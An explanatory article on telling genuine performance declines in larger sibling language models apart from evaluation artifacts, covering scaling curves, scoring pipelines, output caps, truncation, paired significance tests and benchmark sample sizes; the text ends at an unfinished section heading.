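# When a larger AI model scores below its smaller sibling: telling real declines from evaluation artifacts

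## Model families, scaling curves and how an answer becomes a score

AI developers usually release a language model in several sizes under one name. The larger versions cost more to run, and most users expect them to be more capable. They usually do score higher on tests, but there are exceptions. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) introduces a family of models that take in images as well as text. On BLINK, a test of visual perception, the 8B model scores 69.1, while the 32B model, about four times its size, scores 67.3.

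The 32B model may score lower because it really is worse at the task. It may also have produced good answers that the testing software failed to count, or been run with settings that suited it badly. The gap may also be luck, since a slightly different set of questions would have given slightly different scores. An *evaluation artifact* is a difference that comes from how the models were measured rather than from what they can do. Telling artifacts from real declines takes some knowledge of what "larger" means and how a test score is produced.

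### What "larger" means

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. An "8B" model has eight billion of them. Developers train the model by giving it text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, having it predict each next token, and repeatedly adjusting the parameters to improve its predictions. The average prediction error is the *loss*. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens.

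Model size can be ambiguous. The largest Qwen3-VL model, a *mixture-of-experts* model, has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion of them for each token. It is far larger than the 32B model in total parameters but smaller in parameters used per token.

Models released under one name form a *model family*, and its members are *siblings*. Siblings usually share a design and training recipe, so comparing them isolates the effect of size better than comparing two companies' models, though not completely. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues point out in *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) that siblings can differ in their training data, in the component that processes images and in the later training that shapes their behavior. They also left closed commercial models out of their study because outsiders do not know how large those models are.

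A *scaling curve* plots performance against model size, training data or compute. The best-known curves are for loss. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss falls as a power law in each of the three. For model size the law is L(N) = (N_c/N)^α, where N is the number of parameters and N_c and α are constants fitted to data. The law for training data has the same form with an exponent of 0.095, so doubling the data lowers the loss by about 6%, and increasing it tenfold lowers the loss by about 20%.

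Adding parameters helps less if the training data does not grow too. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and concluded that, to get the most from a compute budget, developers should double the training tokens whenever they double the parameters. Their 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla used the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but four times as much training data, and it beat Gopher on a large range of tests. The rule of thumb from this work is about 20 training tokens per parameter, or 160 billion tokens for an 8B model and 640 billion for a 32B one. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers now often train small models far past that ratio because the result is a small model that is cheap to run. The smaller model in a modern family may therefore have been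 trained on many more tokens per parameter than the larger one.

A larger sibling is expected to score higher because, with a similar recipe and no less data, more parameters give a lower loss, and a lower loss usually brings higher scores on other tasks. The link from loss to test scores is the weaker of the two. In *Inverse Scaling*, which reports on a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) stress that predicting human text differs from many of the tasks people give these models, so better prediction could make some failures more common. It is still reasonable to expect the larger model to score higher. When Saxena and colleagues compared siblings on individual question categories, using 19 models and eight standard tests (*benchmarks*), the larger one was ahead in 74.8% of the comparisons.

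Scaling is *monotonic* when the score never falls as models grow. *Inverse scaling* means that the score falls as models grow over the range tested. In *U-shaped scaling*, the score falls and then rises again among larger models. McKenzie and colleagues also describe an inverted U, where the score rises and then falls. Any curve that drops somewhere is *non-monotonic*, including irregular curves that fit none of these shapes. On one set of 29 engineering questions, Saxena and colleagues found that the eight InternVL3.5 models scored 27.6%, 48.3%, 44.8%, 31.0%, 51.7%, 58.6%, 62.1% and 27.6%, from smallest to largest. They use "inverse scaling" for any pair of siblings in which the smaller one does better. In the stricter sense used here, such a pair shows only that scaling is non-monotonic, and scores from the whole family are needed to identify the curve's shape.

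### From question to score

A model may be capable of answering a multiple-choice question correctly and still get no credit. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited the steps between question and score for eight cybersecurity benchmarks and ten models. They found that a single choice in the testing software could change a model's score by more than 80 percentage points.

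The software first puts the question into a *prompt template*, which contains instructions, sometimes a few solved examples, and the special markers that separate the user's words from the model's. A template can work for some models and fail for others. One benchmark's template showed the desired answer format with a literal placeholder in it. Four of the ten models returned nothing usable, and one of those four returned the placeholder itself. Berriche and colleagues fixed this by removing the placeholder from the template.

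The model then generates its answer one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software either picks the most likely one (*greedy decoding*) or draws one at random, weighted by those probabilities. For the benchmark with the faulty placeholder, the paper specified random draws, but the published script used greedy decoding. For one model, switching between the two changed whether the answer was right on 274 of 500 questions.

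A model stops generating when it produces an end marker, when its text contains a stop string chosen by the evaluator, or when it reaches the *output cap*, the maximum number of tokens it may produce. One benchmark used a line break as its stop string. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the software cut it off at a line break in the opening lines of that reasoning. Letting the model finish and removing the reasoning before marking the answer raised its score by 85.9 points.

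An evaluator may receive no answer because the model declines on safety grounds, or because a separate filter blocks the question or the answer. All three cases count as *refusals*. If the scoring software finds no letter and marks the question wrong, the score does not distinguish a refusal from ignorance. An *abstention*, where the model says it does not know, is different because it gives some evidence of what the model knows.

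If the reply contains an answer, a rule or a second model has to pick the final choice out of the text, a step called *answer extraction*. One benchmark's rule took the first option letter in the reply, so a reply that began by ruling out option A would count as an A. A model that wrote explanations where the rule expected only a letter scored 48 points below its peers.

The software then compares the extracted letter with the answer key, which may itself be wrong, so that a correct answer is marked incorrect. Berriche and colleagues checked 998 questions on which most models disagreed with the key and confirmed 238 errors. Because they selected suspicious questions, this proportion is not an error rate for the benchmarks as a whole.

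Finally, the evaluator averages the marks, dividing by the number of all questions or only of those with a readable answer. Some evaluators skip most of these steps by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D instead of having it generate text. The whole process from prompt format to mark is the *scoring path*.

### Splitting a score into its losses

If every answer that goes missing on the way earns zero, the score S is a product of four factors:

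S = (1 − r)(1 − t)(1 − x)a

Here r is the share of questions that end in a refusal, t is the share of the remaining answers that the output cap cuts off, x is the share of finished answers that extraction misses, and a is the accuracy on the answers that remain. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter version, in which accuracy equals the completion rate times the accuracy on completed answers. On a logical reasoning test, this version distinguished models that finished but were wrong from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which often ran out of tokens but were usually right when they finished.

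The following example uses invented numbers. The counts are per 1,000 questions, rounded.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | r = 1%: 10 | r = 8%: 80 |
| Cut off | t = 1%: 10 | t = 10%: 92 |
| Missed by extraction | x = 2%: 20 | x = 5%: 41 |
| Compared with the key | 960 | 787 |
| Correct | a = 70%: 672 | a = 80%: 629 |
| Score S | 67.2% | 62.9% |

The larger model is ten points more accurate on the answers that are checked against the key, but its overall score is 4.3 points lower. The output cap causes most of the loss. If the truncation rate were 1% and everything else stayed the same, the larger model would score 69.2% and take the lead. Cutting refusals to 1% instead would give 67.7%, barely enough to lead, and cutting extraction misses to 2% would give 64.9%, which is not enough.

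Failed answer extraction and truncation can affect either sibling more, so they can exaggerate a larger model's lead as well as hide it. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a common pattern-matching extractor on GPQA, a hard science test, missed 21.2% of answers from the 70B Apertus model and 4.9% from the 8B model. In the Gemma 3 family, misses fell with size, from 12.5% at 1B to 3.6% at 27B. Truncation can also severely affect small models. On *ArgGYM* (2026), a reasoning benchmark, the 0.8B and 2B Qwen3.5 models in thinking mode failed to finish 99.2% and 82.6% of their answers, respectively.

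The accuracy a is not a reliable measure of the model's true ability, because it covers only the questions that got through, and those are not a random sample. Hard questions tend to need long answers, and refusals cluster around sensitive topics. In the invented example, 213 of the larger model's 1,000 answers are missing. Its score with nothing lost would be 62.9% if all of those were wrong and 84.3% if all were right. The same range for the smaller model is 67.2% to 71.2%. The ranges overlap, so we can't tell from the table which model is better. But the larger model would need to get only about 39% of its missing questions right to be ahead, however the smaller one did on its own.

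Berriche and colleagues found an extreme case of this. On one task, the extractor could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers, and both were correct. The model's accuracy was therefore 100% over the readable answers but 0.2% over all the questions. Under a standardized prompt, settings and extraction rule, it scored 70.9%.

Benchmarks differ in how they score lost answers. *JMed48k* (2026), built from Japanese medical licensing exams, counts refusals, unreadable answers and technical errors as wrong, so that a model cannot raise its score by skipping hard questions. *AusClinBench* (2026), on Australian clinical policy, excludes failed calls and unreadable replies from the score and reports them separately. This choice can determine which model ranks higher. In the invented example, the smaller model leads 67.2% to 62.9% if every lost answer counts as wrong, but the larger one leads 80%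 to 70% if every lost answer is dropped.

### What a ranking can answer

Which of those two rankings is more useful depends on what the reader wants to know. Neither 62.9% nor 80% is the right figure for someone who wants to know what a model *can* do, for instance whether it could help an attacker break into a computer system. For this purpose, a refusal, a cut-off answer or a misread letter is missing information, and the evaluator should try to recover it.

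Someone else may want to know how the model performs with a particular template, cap and extraction rule. For that purpose, 62.9% is correct, as long as those settings are reported with it. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) suggests reading a result as a statement about a model and its test conditions. A benchmark can also make the format part of the task. *ArgGYM* requires a valid answer, so it counts a missing answer field as a failure and reports accuracy on properly formatted answers only as a diagnostic.

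Customers care about what the released product delivers, so a study of the product should count refusals as results. If a filter blocks a nurse's question about a drug dose, the nurse gets no answer, regardless of what the model could have written. A study of what the model can do should treat the same refusal as an artifact.

Developers' own test scores may not match what customers get, because evaluators usually test a model through its programming interface (API), whereas most people use a chatbot. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared seven systems both ways. It excluded refusals and unreadable answers from its scores, but this can have made little difference because 99.9% of the answers yielded a valid mark. Output caps need the same care as refusals, because customers get the caps that a company built into its product but not those that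 an evaluator picked for convenience.

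## Checking that the gap is larger than chance

Qwen's developers reported a 1.8-point lead for the 8B Qwen3-VL model over the 32B one. When Saxena and colleagues ran the same two models on BLINK, the 32B model scored higher, 66.7 to 65.9. Different prompts or settings may explain part of the reversal, but gaps of one or two points can also appear or disappear by chance. It makes sense to check for chance first, because the check needs only a list of which questions each model got right.

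Luck affects benchmark scores because the questions are a sample. BLINK's 1,901 questions represent all the similar questions its makers could have written. The *standard error* measures how much a score typically varies with the choice of questions. It can be large even in careful work. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, reports standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points for eight leading models on the GPQA Diamond science test. Two models three points apart on that test could easily be equally good.

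### Comparing the models question by question

Sibling models answer the same questions and tend to miss the same ones, so if a sample happens to be easy, both scores rise and the gap barely moves. Evaluators who treat the two scores as independent therefore overstate the uncertainty of the gap. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model and a compressed copy that both score about 50% and differ on 10% of the questions. Treating their scores as independent makes the standard error of the gap about 2.2 times too large.

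A better method compares the models on each question. Let b be the number of questions that only the smaller model answers correctly, and c the number that only the larger one does. These b + c questions are the *discordant items*. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, are no evidence of which is better. The difference b − c is the *net*, and dividing it by the total number of questions n gives the gap in accuracy.

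If the models are equally good, each discordant item is like a fair coin toss. McNemar's exact test, named after the statistician who published the original version in 1947, gives the probability that b + c tosses would produce at least b heads:

p = [C(b+c, b) + C(b+c, b+1) + … + C(b+c, b+c)] / 2^(b+c)

Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. The formula gives a one-sided p-value, which suits an evaluator who planned from the start to look for declines. Someone who noticed the gap first, and would have been just as interested in a gap in the other direction, should double the p-value.

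The comparison by Saxena and colleagues with the largest net pits Qwen3-VL 4B against Qwen3-VL 30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters that uses 3 billion for each token. On 150 jigsaw questions, b was 45 and c was 9. The smaller model scored 84% and the larger one 60%, a gap of 36/150, or 24 points. The standard error of the gap is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

which comes to about 4.5 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 15 to 33 points. There is also a quick approximation to the exact test, z = (b − c)/√(b + c), which counts how many standard errors the result lies from zero. Here z is about 4.9. (Dividing 24 by 4.5 gives a bit more, because z uses the slightly larger standard error that would apply if the true gap were zero.) The exact one-sided p is about 0.0000004. Luck in the choice of questions is not a plausible explanation.

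Most of the gaps in the study are much weaker evidence of a real decline. On 80 questions about hallucination, InternVL3.5 4B beat its 8B sibling with b = 8 and c = 3. Eleven fair coin tosses give eight or more heads about 11% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that the 8B model is worse. The table adds two more comparisons from the study in which b also exceeds c by 5.

| Comparison | Questions | b | c | Gap in points | One-sided p |
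|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B and 30B-A3B, jigsaw | 150 | 45 | 9 | 24.0 | 0.0000004 |
| InternVL3.5 1B and 2B, analog electronics | 39 | 5 | 0 | 12.8 | 0.03 |
| InternVL3.5 4B and 8B, hallucination | 80 | 8 | 3 | 6.3 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 3 4B and 12B, mechanics of materials | 364 | 73 | 68 | 1.4 | 0.37 |

A net difference of five questions is fairly surprising if the models disagree on only five questions, but ordinary if they disagree on 141. Evaluators should therefore publish b and c, the numbers of questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, as well as the two scores.

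### Testing many gaps at once

Two equally good models will produce a p-value below 0.05 up to one time in twenty, so an evaluator who makes thousands of comparisons will find many such p-values by chance. Saxena and colleagues compared siblings on every question category with at least 20 questions, for a total of 10,434 comparisons. They reported the 375 in which the smaller model had a net lead of at least 5. Of these, 133 had a one-sided p-value below 0.05.

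A net difference of four or fewer can't reach that threshold (the best case, four to zero, gives 0.0625), so 133 is also the total for all 10,434 comparisons. If every pair of siblings were equally good, chance alone could have produced up to about 520. It probably produced fewer here, because larger models really are better in most categories, which makes flukes in the smaller model's favor less likely, and because the exact test falls below 0.05 less than one time in twenty when there are few discordant items. Some of the 133 may therefore be real, but the raw count doesn't show which.

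The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. That gives about 0.000005 here, and the jigsaw result still passes. It is a strict rule, and with this many comparisons it will miss a lot of real differences. The *Benjamini–Hochberg correction* is more lenient. It aims to keep false alarms to an expected 5% of the results declared significant:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
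2. Compare the k-th p-value with 0.05 × k/m.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value is no greater than that limit.
4. Declare that result and all those before it significant.

The outcome depends heavily on m, the number of tests corrected for. In Appendix D of their paper, Saxena and colleagues report that 54 cases remain significant if m is 375, but only 16 do if m is 10,434. The larger m is the right one to use because the 375 cases were selected by searching all 10,434 comparisons, and a correction for 375 tests doesn't account for that search. All 16 remaining cases have a net of at least 16. With the same correction, the larger model was significantly better in 2,478 comparisons.

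Even these 16 results are not all independent. Four come from a single InternVL3.5 model, 30B-A3B, which scored below four smaller siblings on the same 132 forensic questions. Saxena and colleagues describe their p-values as exploratory because the comparisons overlap and because they selected and tested the cases on the same data.

### Regression to the mean

Selecting and testing on the same data causes another problem when someone tries to fix the larger model's failures. Suppose an evaluator collects the questions that only the smaller model got right, changes the prompt and runs both models on them again. The larger model starts at 0% on these questions and the smaller one at 100%, so the gap can't grow. Some of the original results were luck that won't repeat, so the gap will shrink through *regression to the mean* even if the new prompt is no better.

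Suppose two equally good models each have a 70% chance of answering any of 1,000 questions correctly. On average, the smaller model will be right and the larger one wrong on 210 of them. If both models answer those 210 questions again, each will get about 70% right. The larger model will seem to have gained about 147 correct answers and the smaller one to have lost about 63, though neither model has changed.

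Real questions differ in difficulty, so the effect is usually milder than this. It may still account for part of a result in the vision-language study. Saxena and colleagues reran their 375 cases with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the median net fell from 8 to 0. The larger models recovered 43.5% of the questions they had lost, while the smaller model's accuracy fell in 251 of the 375 cases. Step-by-step reasoning may have helped the larger models, but regression to the mean would also raise the larger model's score and lower the smaller one's, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

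An unchanged rerun is a nearly useless control with deterministic decoding, because the model repeats almost all of its answers, including those that were right or wrong by luck. When Kübler and colleagues reran Llama-3.1 8B Instruct at temperature 0 (greedy decoding), only 1.3% of the items switched between right and wrong. At temperature 0.3, which adds some randomness, about 20% switched on the benchmark MMLU-Pro. An evaluator who sees the same failures twice and then sees many of them vanish under a new prompt will naturally credit the prompt, though a trivial change might have had the same effect. Shuffling the answer options is one such change. In the strongest BLINK cases, the smaller model stayed ahead under every reordering that Saxena and colleagues tried.

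To avoid selecting and testing on the same data, an evaluator can divide the questions at random, use the first half to find the categories where the larger model does worse, and count b and c only in the second half. A prompt that seems to fix the problem can likewise be chosen on the first half and tested on the second. Splitting the data leaves a smaller sample for the test, but a strong result can still be significant. If half of the jigsaw questions gave half as many discordant items in the same proportion, z would still be about 3.5. To study individual failed questions, the evaluator can instead sample several answers to each question, use some of them to pick the questions, and keep the others for measuring the models.

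### When the mix of questions changes

Close rankings can also depend on which kinds of questions a benchmark includes. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, studied this with five benchmarks and between 1,823 and 5,000 models on each. They grouped the models into families by name, such as Qwen or Llama, and split the models into two halves, keeping each uploader's models in the same half.

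In one half, they looked for questions that some families answered correctly more often than their general ability would predict. They dropped the 50% of questions where this effect was strongest and reweighted the rest to preserve the original mix of subjects and difficulty. Then they rescored the models in the other half and repeated the procedure with the halves swapped. For comparison, they scored the models on 1,000 random subsets with the same length and mix.

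Among pairs of same-family models whose full scores were within one point, 20.4% to 33.2% changed order on the selected questions, depending on the benchmark. On random subsets, the typical rate was 10.2% to 31.7%. The rate was about ten percentage points higher on the selected questions than on random ones for four benchmarks, but no different for the fifth, WinoGrande. Pairs from different families changed order more often on those four benchmarks, at 30.9% to 47.1%.

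A near-tie carries some information, because about half of the pairs would reverse if the original order meant nothing. It is less clear how much it carries for official siblings, because Zheng and Yang's same-family pairs are models that share a name but come from different uploaders, and many pairs are not two sizes of model from one developer. Some of the reversals also come from using half as many questions. Still, a lead of less than a point is weak evidence if dropping half the questions at random can reverse it in a tenth to a third of cases.

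### How many questions are enough

An evaluator can work out in advance whether a benchmark is large enough. Let d be the share of discordant items and g the true gap, both written as fractions. The number of questions needed is approximately

n = 7.85 × d / g²

The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 sets a two-sided threshold of p = 0.05, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) derives a slightly more exact version that gives almost the same answer for small gaps.

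| Share of discordant items | Questions to detect 2 points | Questions to detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2,000 | about 310 |
| 20% | about 3,900 | about 630 |
| 35% | about 6,900 | about 1,100 |

The best way to estimate d is a pilot run with both models. Without one, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that d is near A(1 − A) for models with accuracy A, or 21% at 70% accuracy. Very similar models disagree less. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) reports a median d of 12% across 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. Siblings of different sizes can disagree far more, as on the jigsaw questions, where d was 36%.

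The same formula gives the smallest gap that an evaluator can reliably detect with n questions, which is 2.8 × √(d/n). *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) works through a case with 200 questions and 35 discordant items, where the smallest such gap is 8.3 points. If d is 20% on BLINK, an evaluator can reliably detect gaps of at least about 2.9 points with its 1,901 questions. Reliably detecting the 1.8-point gap between the two Qwen3-VL models would take about 4,800 questions. For a single category of 150 questions, the smallest detectable gap is around ten points.

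Published rankings often fail this standard. Kotawala examined 40 comparisons among five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found 11 gaps too small for the benchmarks to detect reliably. Every gap of up to two points failed, and every gap above five points passed. *evalci* (2026) introduces software for these tests and uses it to reanalyze a public ranking. It finds that a third of the gaps between neighboring models are not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

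Even these calculations can be optimistic, because they treat each question as independent evidence, and questions on one subject often favor the same model. Kotawala found two adjacent models in the MMLU-Pro ranking that were 6.6 points apart, a gap that the standard formula says 432 questions would be enough to detect. But the lead was concentrated in a few subjects, and accounting for this raised the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the benchmark's 12,032. The same problem is likely when a larger sibling's losses are concentrated in one or two categories. In that case, it is safer to make a claim about those categories than about the whole benchmark.

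A non-significant result does not show that two siblings are equally good, because a benchmark can be too small to detect a difference. To support a claim of equality, Singh recommends choosing a margin in advance, such as two points, and testing whether the true gap lies inside it. If the models are equal and d is 12%, this test requires about 1,855 questions.

### When to repeat the runs

If a model samples its answers at random, a second run with a new random seed will give a different score on the same questions. Wang separates this *prediction noise* from *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions. At temperatures from 0.7 to 1, prediction noise tends to be larger. Averaging over several runs reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

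The sample-size formula in Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) can account for models answering each question more than once. In a simplified form, if each model answers every question K times, d in the rule above becomes D + P/K, where D is the part due to data noise and P is the part due to prediction noise. If D is 0.05 and P is 0.15, detecting a two-point gap takes about 3,900 questions with one answer per question. With five answers per question, it takes about 1,600 questions, but each model must produce about 7,900 answers instead of 3,900.

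For the same total number of answers, adding new questions is therefore better than repeating old ones. Repeats are worthwhile when the evaluator can't get more questions and the models sample at random. HumanEval, a programming test, has only 164 questions. Wang calculates that two typical models scoring around 50% must differ by about 11 points to reach p < 0.05 if the evaluator treats their scores as independent. Comparing the models question by question lowers that threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

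With deterministic decoding, changing the seed does nothing, so extra runs only make the result look more precise than it is. When runs differ, the evaluator should average each model's marks on each question before comparing the models. Counting five runs of 164 questions as 820 separate questions would make the gap look far more certain than it is. McNemar's test doesn't apply to averaged marks, but the evaluator can use a *paired bootstrap*. The evaluator draws questions at random from the benchmark, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original, then recalculates the gap. After thousands of repetitions, the gap is significant at the 5% level if the middle 95% of the recalculated gaps excludes zero.

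## Checking whether each model finished its answers

A score gap too large to be due to chance can still be an artifact, and unfinished answers are one of the easiest causes to check. If a model reaches its output limit before stating a final answer, the scoring software usually finds no answer and marks the question wrong. Significance tests can't detect this because they are calculated from those marks.

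### How the cap changes a score

Verma ran one model, Qwen3-8B, on the 1,319 questions of GSM8K, a test of grade-school math, and changed only the cap.

| Output cap in tokens | Answers cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.0% | 0.08% |
| 64 | 100.0% | 2.27% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

With a cap of eight tokens, the model got one question right. Almost all of the improvement came between 128 and 512 tokens, because a typical answer was about 290 tokens long. In a second sweep, raising the cap from 1,024 to 4,096 changed seven final answers. None went from wrong to right, and one went from right to wrong. The average answer grew by only three tokens, since a model normally stops when it is done. A generous cap therefore adds little computation on average, although a few very long answers could still use a lot.

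Verma also compared caps of 256 and 1,024 for the same model on 512 of the questions. The higher cap turned 197 wrong answers into right ones and no right answers into wrong ones. McNemar's test on these results gives a one-sided p-value of 1/2^197, so an evaluator who thought they came from two different models might have announced a huge difference in ability.

A truncated answer can still be marked correct. With a 256-token cap, only 40.8% of the answers finished but 51.55% were correct, so the model got credit for truncated answers on at least a tenth of the questions. It had probably already given the result in those answers and was still writing when it reached the cap. The factor (1 − t) in the formula for splitting a score into its losses counts every truncated answer as a zero, so it can overstate how much truncation lowers the score.

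### Which sibling loses more

When two sibling models share a token cap, the one that takes longer to reach its answer loses more accuracy. The difference can be extreme when only one of them reasons at length first. When Verma turned on Qwen3-8B's thinking mode and set a total cap of 256 tokens, the reasoning used all 256 on average, leaving none for the answer, and accuracy was 8.4%.

*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 53 models on 14 simple tasks such as sorting and division. Phi-4-reasoning, a 14B model, averaged 6,066 tokens per answer and scored 72.2%. Phi-4-mini, a 3.8B sibling without the reasoning training, averaged 292 tokens and scored 54.6%. With a 1,024-token cap, Phi-4-reasoning fell to 53.5%, just below Phi-4-mini's uncapped score. The study did not rerun Phi-4-mini with the cap, but that model's answers are so short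 that the cap would probably cut off few of them.

The cap also scrambled the ranking within the Qwen3 family, whose members all reason at similar length.

| Qwen3 model | Average tokens, no tight cap | Score, no tight cap | Score with a 1,024-token cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 3,163 | 50.0% | 27.0% |
| 1.7B | 3,157 | 70.2% | 30.7% |
| 4B | 3,091 | 81.9% | 31.7% |
| 8B | 3,028 | 82.1% | 28.4% |
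| 14B | 3,608 | 86.5% | 35.2% |
| 32B | 2,846 | 84.1% | 30.2% |

The 32B model beats the 1.7B model by about 14 points when both have room to finish, but trails it by half a point under the tight cap. The 32B model wrote less than any of its siblings, but the cap cut off so many answers from every model that most of the differences in ability disappeared, and the small gaps that remained had little to do with size. The 14B model leads the 32B model with or without the tight cap, so this cap did not create that lead.

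A model's average output length is a poor guide to how many points it will lose under the cap. Phi-4-reasoning wrote more than twice as much as Qwen3 32B but lost 19 points, compared with 54. One likely reason is that Phi-4-reasoning often states its answer early and then keeps checking it. The instructions asked for a boxed final answer, and 90% of Phi-4-reasoning's outputs still followed them under the cap, compared with only 45% of Qwen3 32B's.

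Larger models don't always write more. In one example from Srivastava and colleagues, a 70B Llama model uses 2,891 tokens to calculate 5 factorial, while its 8B sibling uses 124. But in their averages, the 8B model uses more tokens (366) than the two 70B models (251 and 313). An evaluator therefore has to measure the lengths on the test in question.

Truncation can also widen the larger sibling's lead, if the smaller one reaches the token limit more often. Some scores from *ArgGYM*, which capped every model at 65,536 tokens, fit this pattern. On a task that involved judging whether claims in an argument hold up, the 2B Qwen3.5 model earned 24.1 points of partial credit out of 100 without thinking and 6.6 with it, while the 4B model earned 79.6 and 75.8. The 4B model's lead grew from 55.5 points to 69.2, although its own score fell. An evaluator needs each model's truncation rate to tell how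 much of that growth was due to truncation.

Capping each model's output in proportion to its usual length doesn't make the comparison fair either. In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) limited four models from different companies to fixed fractions of their normal output on competition math problems. At 30%, Grok 4.1 scored 80% to 90%, depending on the form of reasoning, while GPT-5.1 scored 10% to 27%. At half its usual length, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 17% with step-by-step reasoning and 53% when told to answer without any reasoning. Su and colleagues suggest that incomplete reasoning misleads the model, but the result would look the same if many of the outputs ended before the answer. Either way, no simple correction for length can recover the score a model would have reached with enough room.

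### Why hard questions disappear first

A cap on output length that is harmless on one test can matter a lot on another. *ArgGYM* reports an experiment that trained Qwen3.5-4B further and compared the old and new versions on other benchmarks. On three tests with shorter answers, GSM8K, MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro, scores changed by at most 0.6 points. On each of the three tests with the longest answers, the gain was larger and the new version also finished more often.

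| Test | Cut off before training | Cut off after training | Gain on all questions | Gain where both versions finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 6.6% | 1.5% | 5.4 points | 1.9 points |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 13.5% | 6.6% | 5.3 points | 2.1 points |
| BBEH (mixed reasoning) | 11.6% | 7.1% | 2.6 points | 1.1 points |

Much of the apparent improvement came from more answers finishing in time. In the last column, the gains on GPQA Diamond and BBEH are small enough to be chance. Differences in truncation can also account for much of the apparent gap between siblings of different sizes, and an evaluator who checks truncation only on an easy test will miss them.

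Scoring only the finished answers gives the model that hits the output limit more often an easier test, because hard questions usually take longer to answer. Suppose a benchmark has 500 easy and 500 hard questions. The smaller model finishes everything and gets 90% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones right, for a total of 65%. The larger model is slightly worse, with 90% and 35%, and would score 62.5% if it could finish. The output limit cuts off 300 of its hard answers. If it still gets 35% of the other 200 hard questions right, it scores about 74% on its finished answers and appears to beat the smaller model.

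Compared with 62.5%, counting those 300 as wrong puts the larger model 10.5 points too low, at 52%. Dropping them puts it 11.8 points too high, at 74.3% (520 correct answers out of 700), and makes it look nine points better than the smaller model.

Comparing the models only on the 700 questions that both finished is safer. In this example, the smaller model would score about 75.7% on them, which puts the models in the right order but shrinks the gap from 2.5 points to 1.4. This comparison still leaves out most of the hard questions, where a larger model would often be expected to outperform a smaller one, and the only real remedy is to let both models finish their answers.

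### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking*, published by Apple researchers in June 2025, started a well-known argument about output limits. The paper tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, and the models had to write out every move. Their accuracy collapsed at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves.

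A reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), attributed the failures to the test, arguing that long move lists ran into the models' output limits and that some puzzles in another of the paper's tasks, River Crossing, had no solution. Failing an impossible puzzle is not evidence about a model's reasoning, so such puzzles should not count. The reply also reported a preliminary test in which several models wrote a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Their accuracy was very high and they used under 5,000 tokens, although the full solution has 32,767 moves.

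The program test shows that the models knew the method, but not that they could carry it out for hundreds of moves without a mistake, as the original task required. The standard program is also short and widely published, so a model may be able to reproduce it from memory.

Output limits matter more as the number of disks grows. If each move takes about ten tokens, writing the solution once takes roughly 2,600 tokens for eight disks, 41,000 for 12 and 330,000 for 15. A cap could easily explain a failure at 15 disks but is unlikely to explain one at eight. The Apple researchers dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks for this reason. They also found that the first wrong move came early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and within the first 100 or so of about 1,000 moves with ten, so a higher limit would not have fixed those answers.

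Later work also suggests that running out of tokens does not explain most failures on the smaller puzzles. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reran the Tower of Hanoi with up to eight disks and a budget of 30,000 tokens. No answers hit the limit, and the paper concludes that token limits were not the main constraint. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes one attempt by Qwen3-4B at seven disks. The model made 22 correct moves, then an illegal one, and finished its answer at step 63 by wrongly declaring the puzzle solved.

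A low truncation rate does not show that length played no part in a model's failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) recounts that, in the original results, the models used far fewer tokens once the puzzles went beyond what they could solve. An answer that gets shorter is not hitting a cap, but a model may also give up early because a complete list would be very long, and the software would then record a normal stop. It therefore helps to read a sample of the failed answers as well.

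### How to run the check

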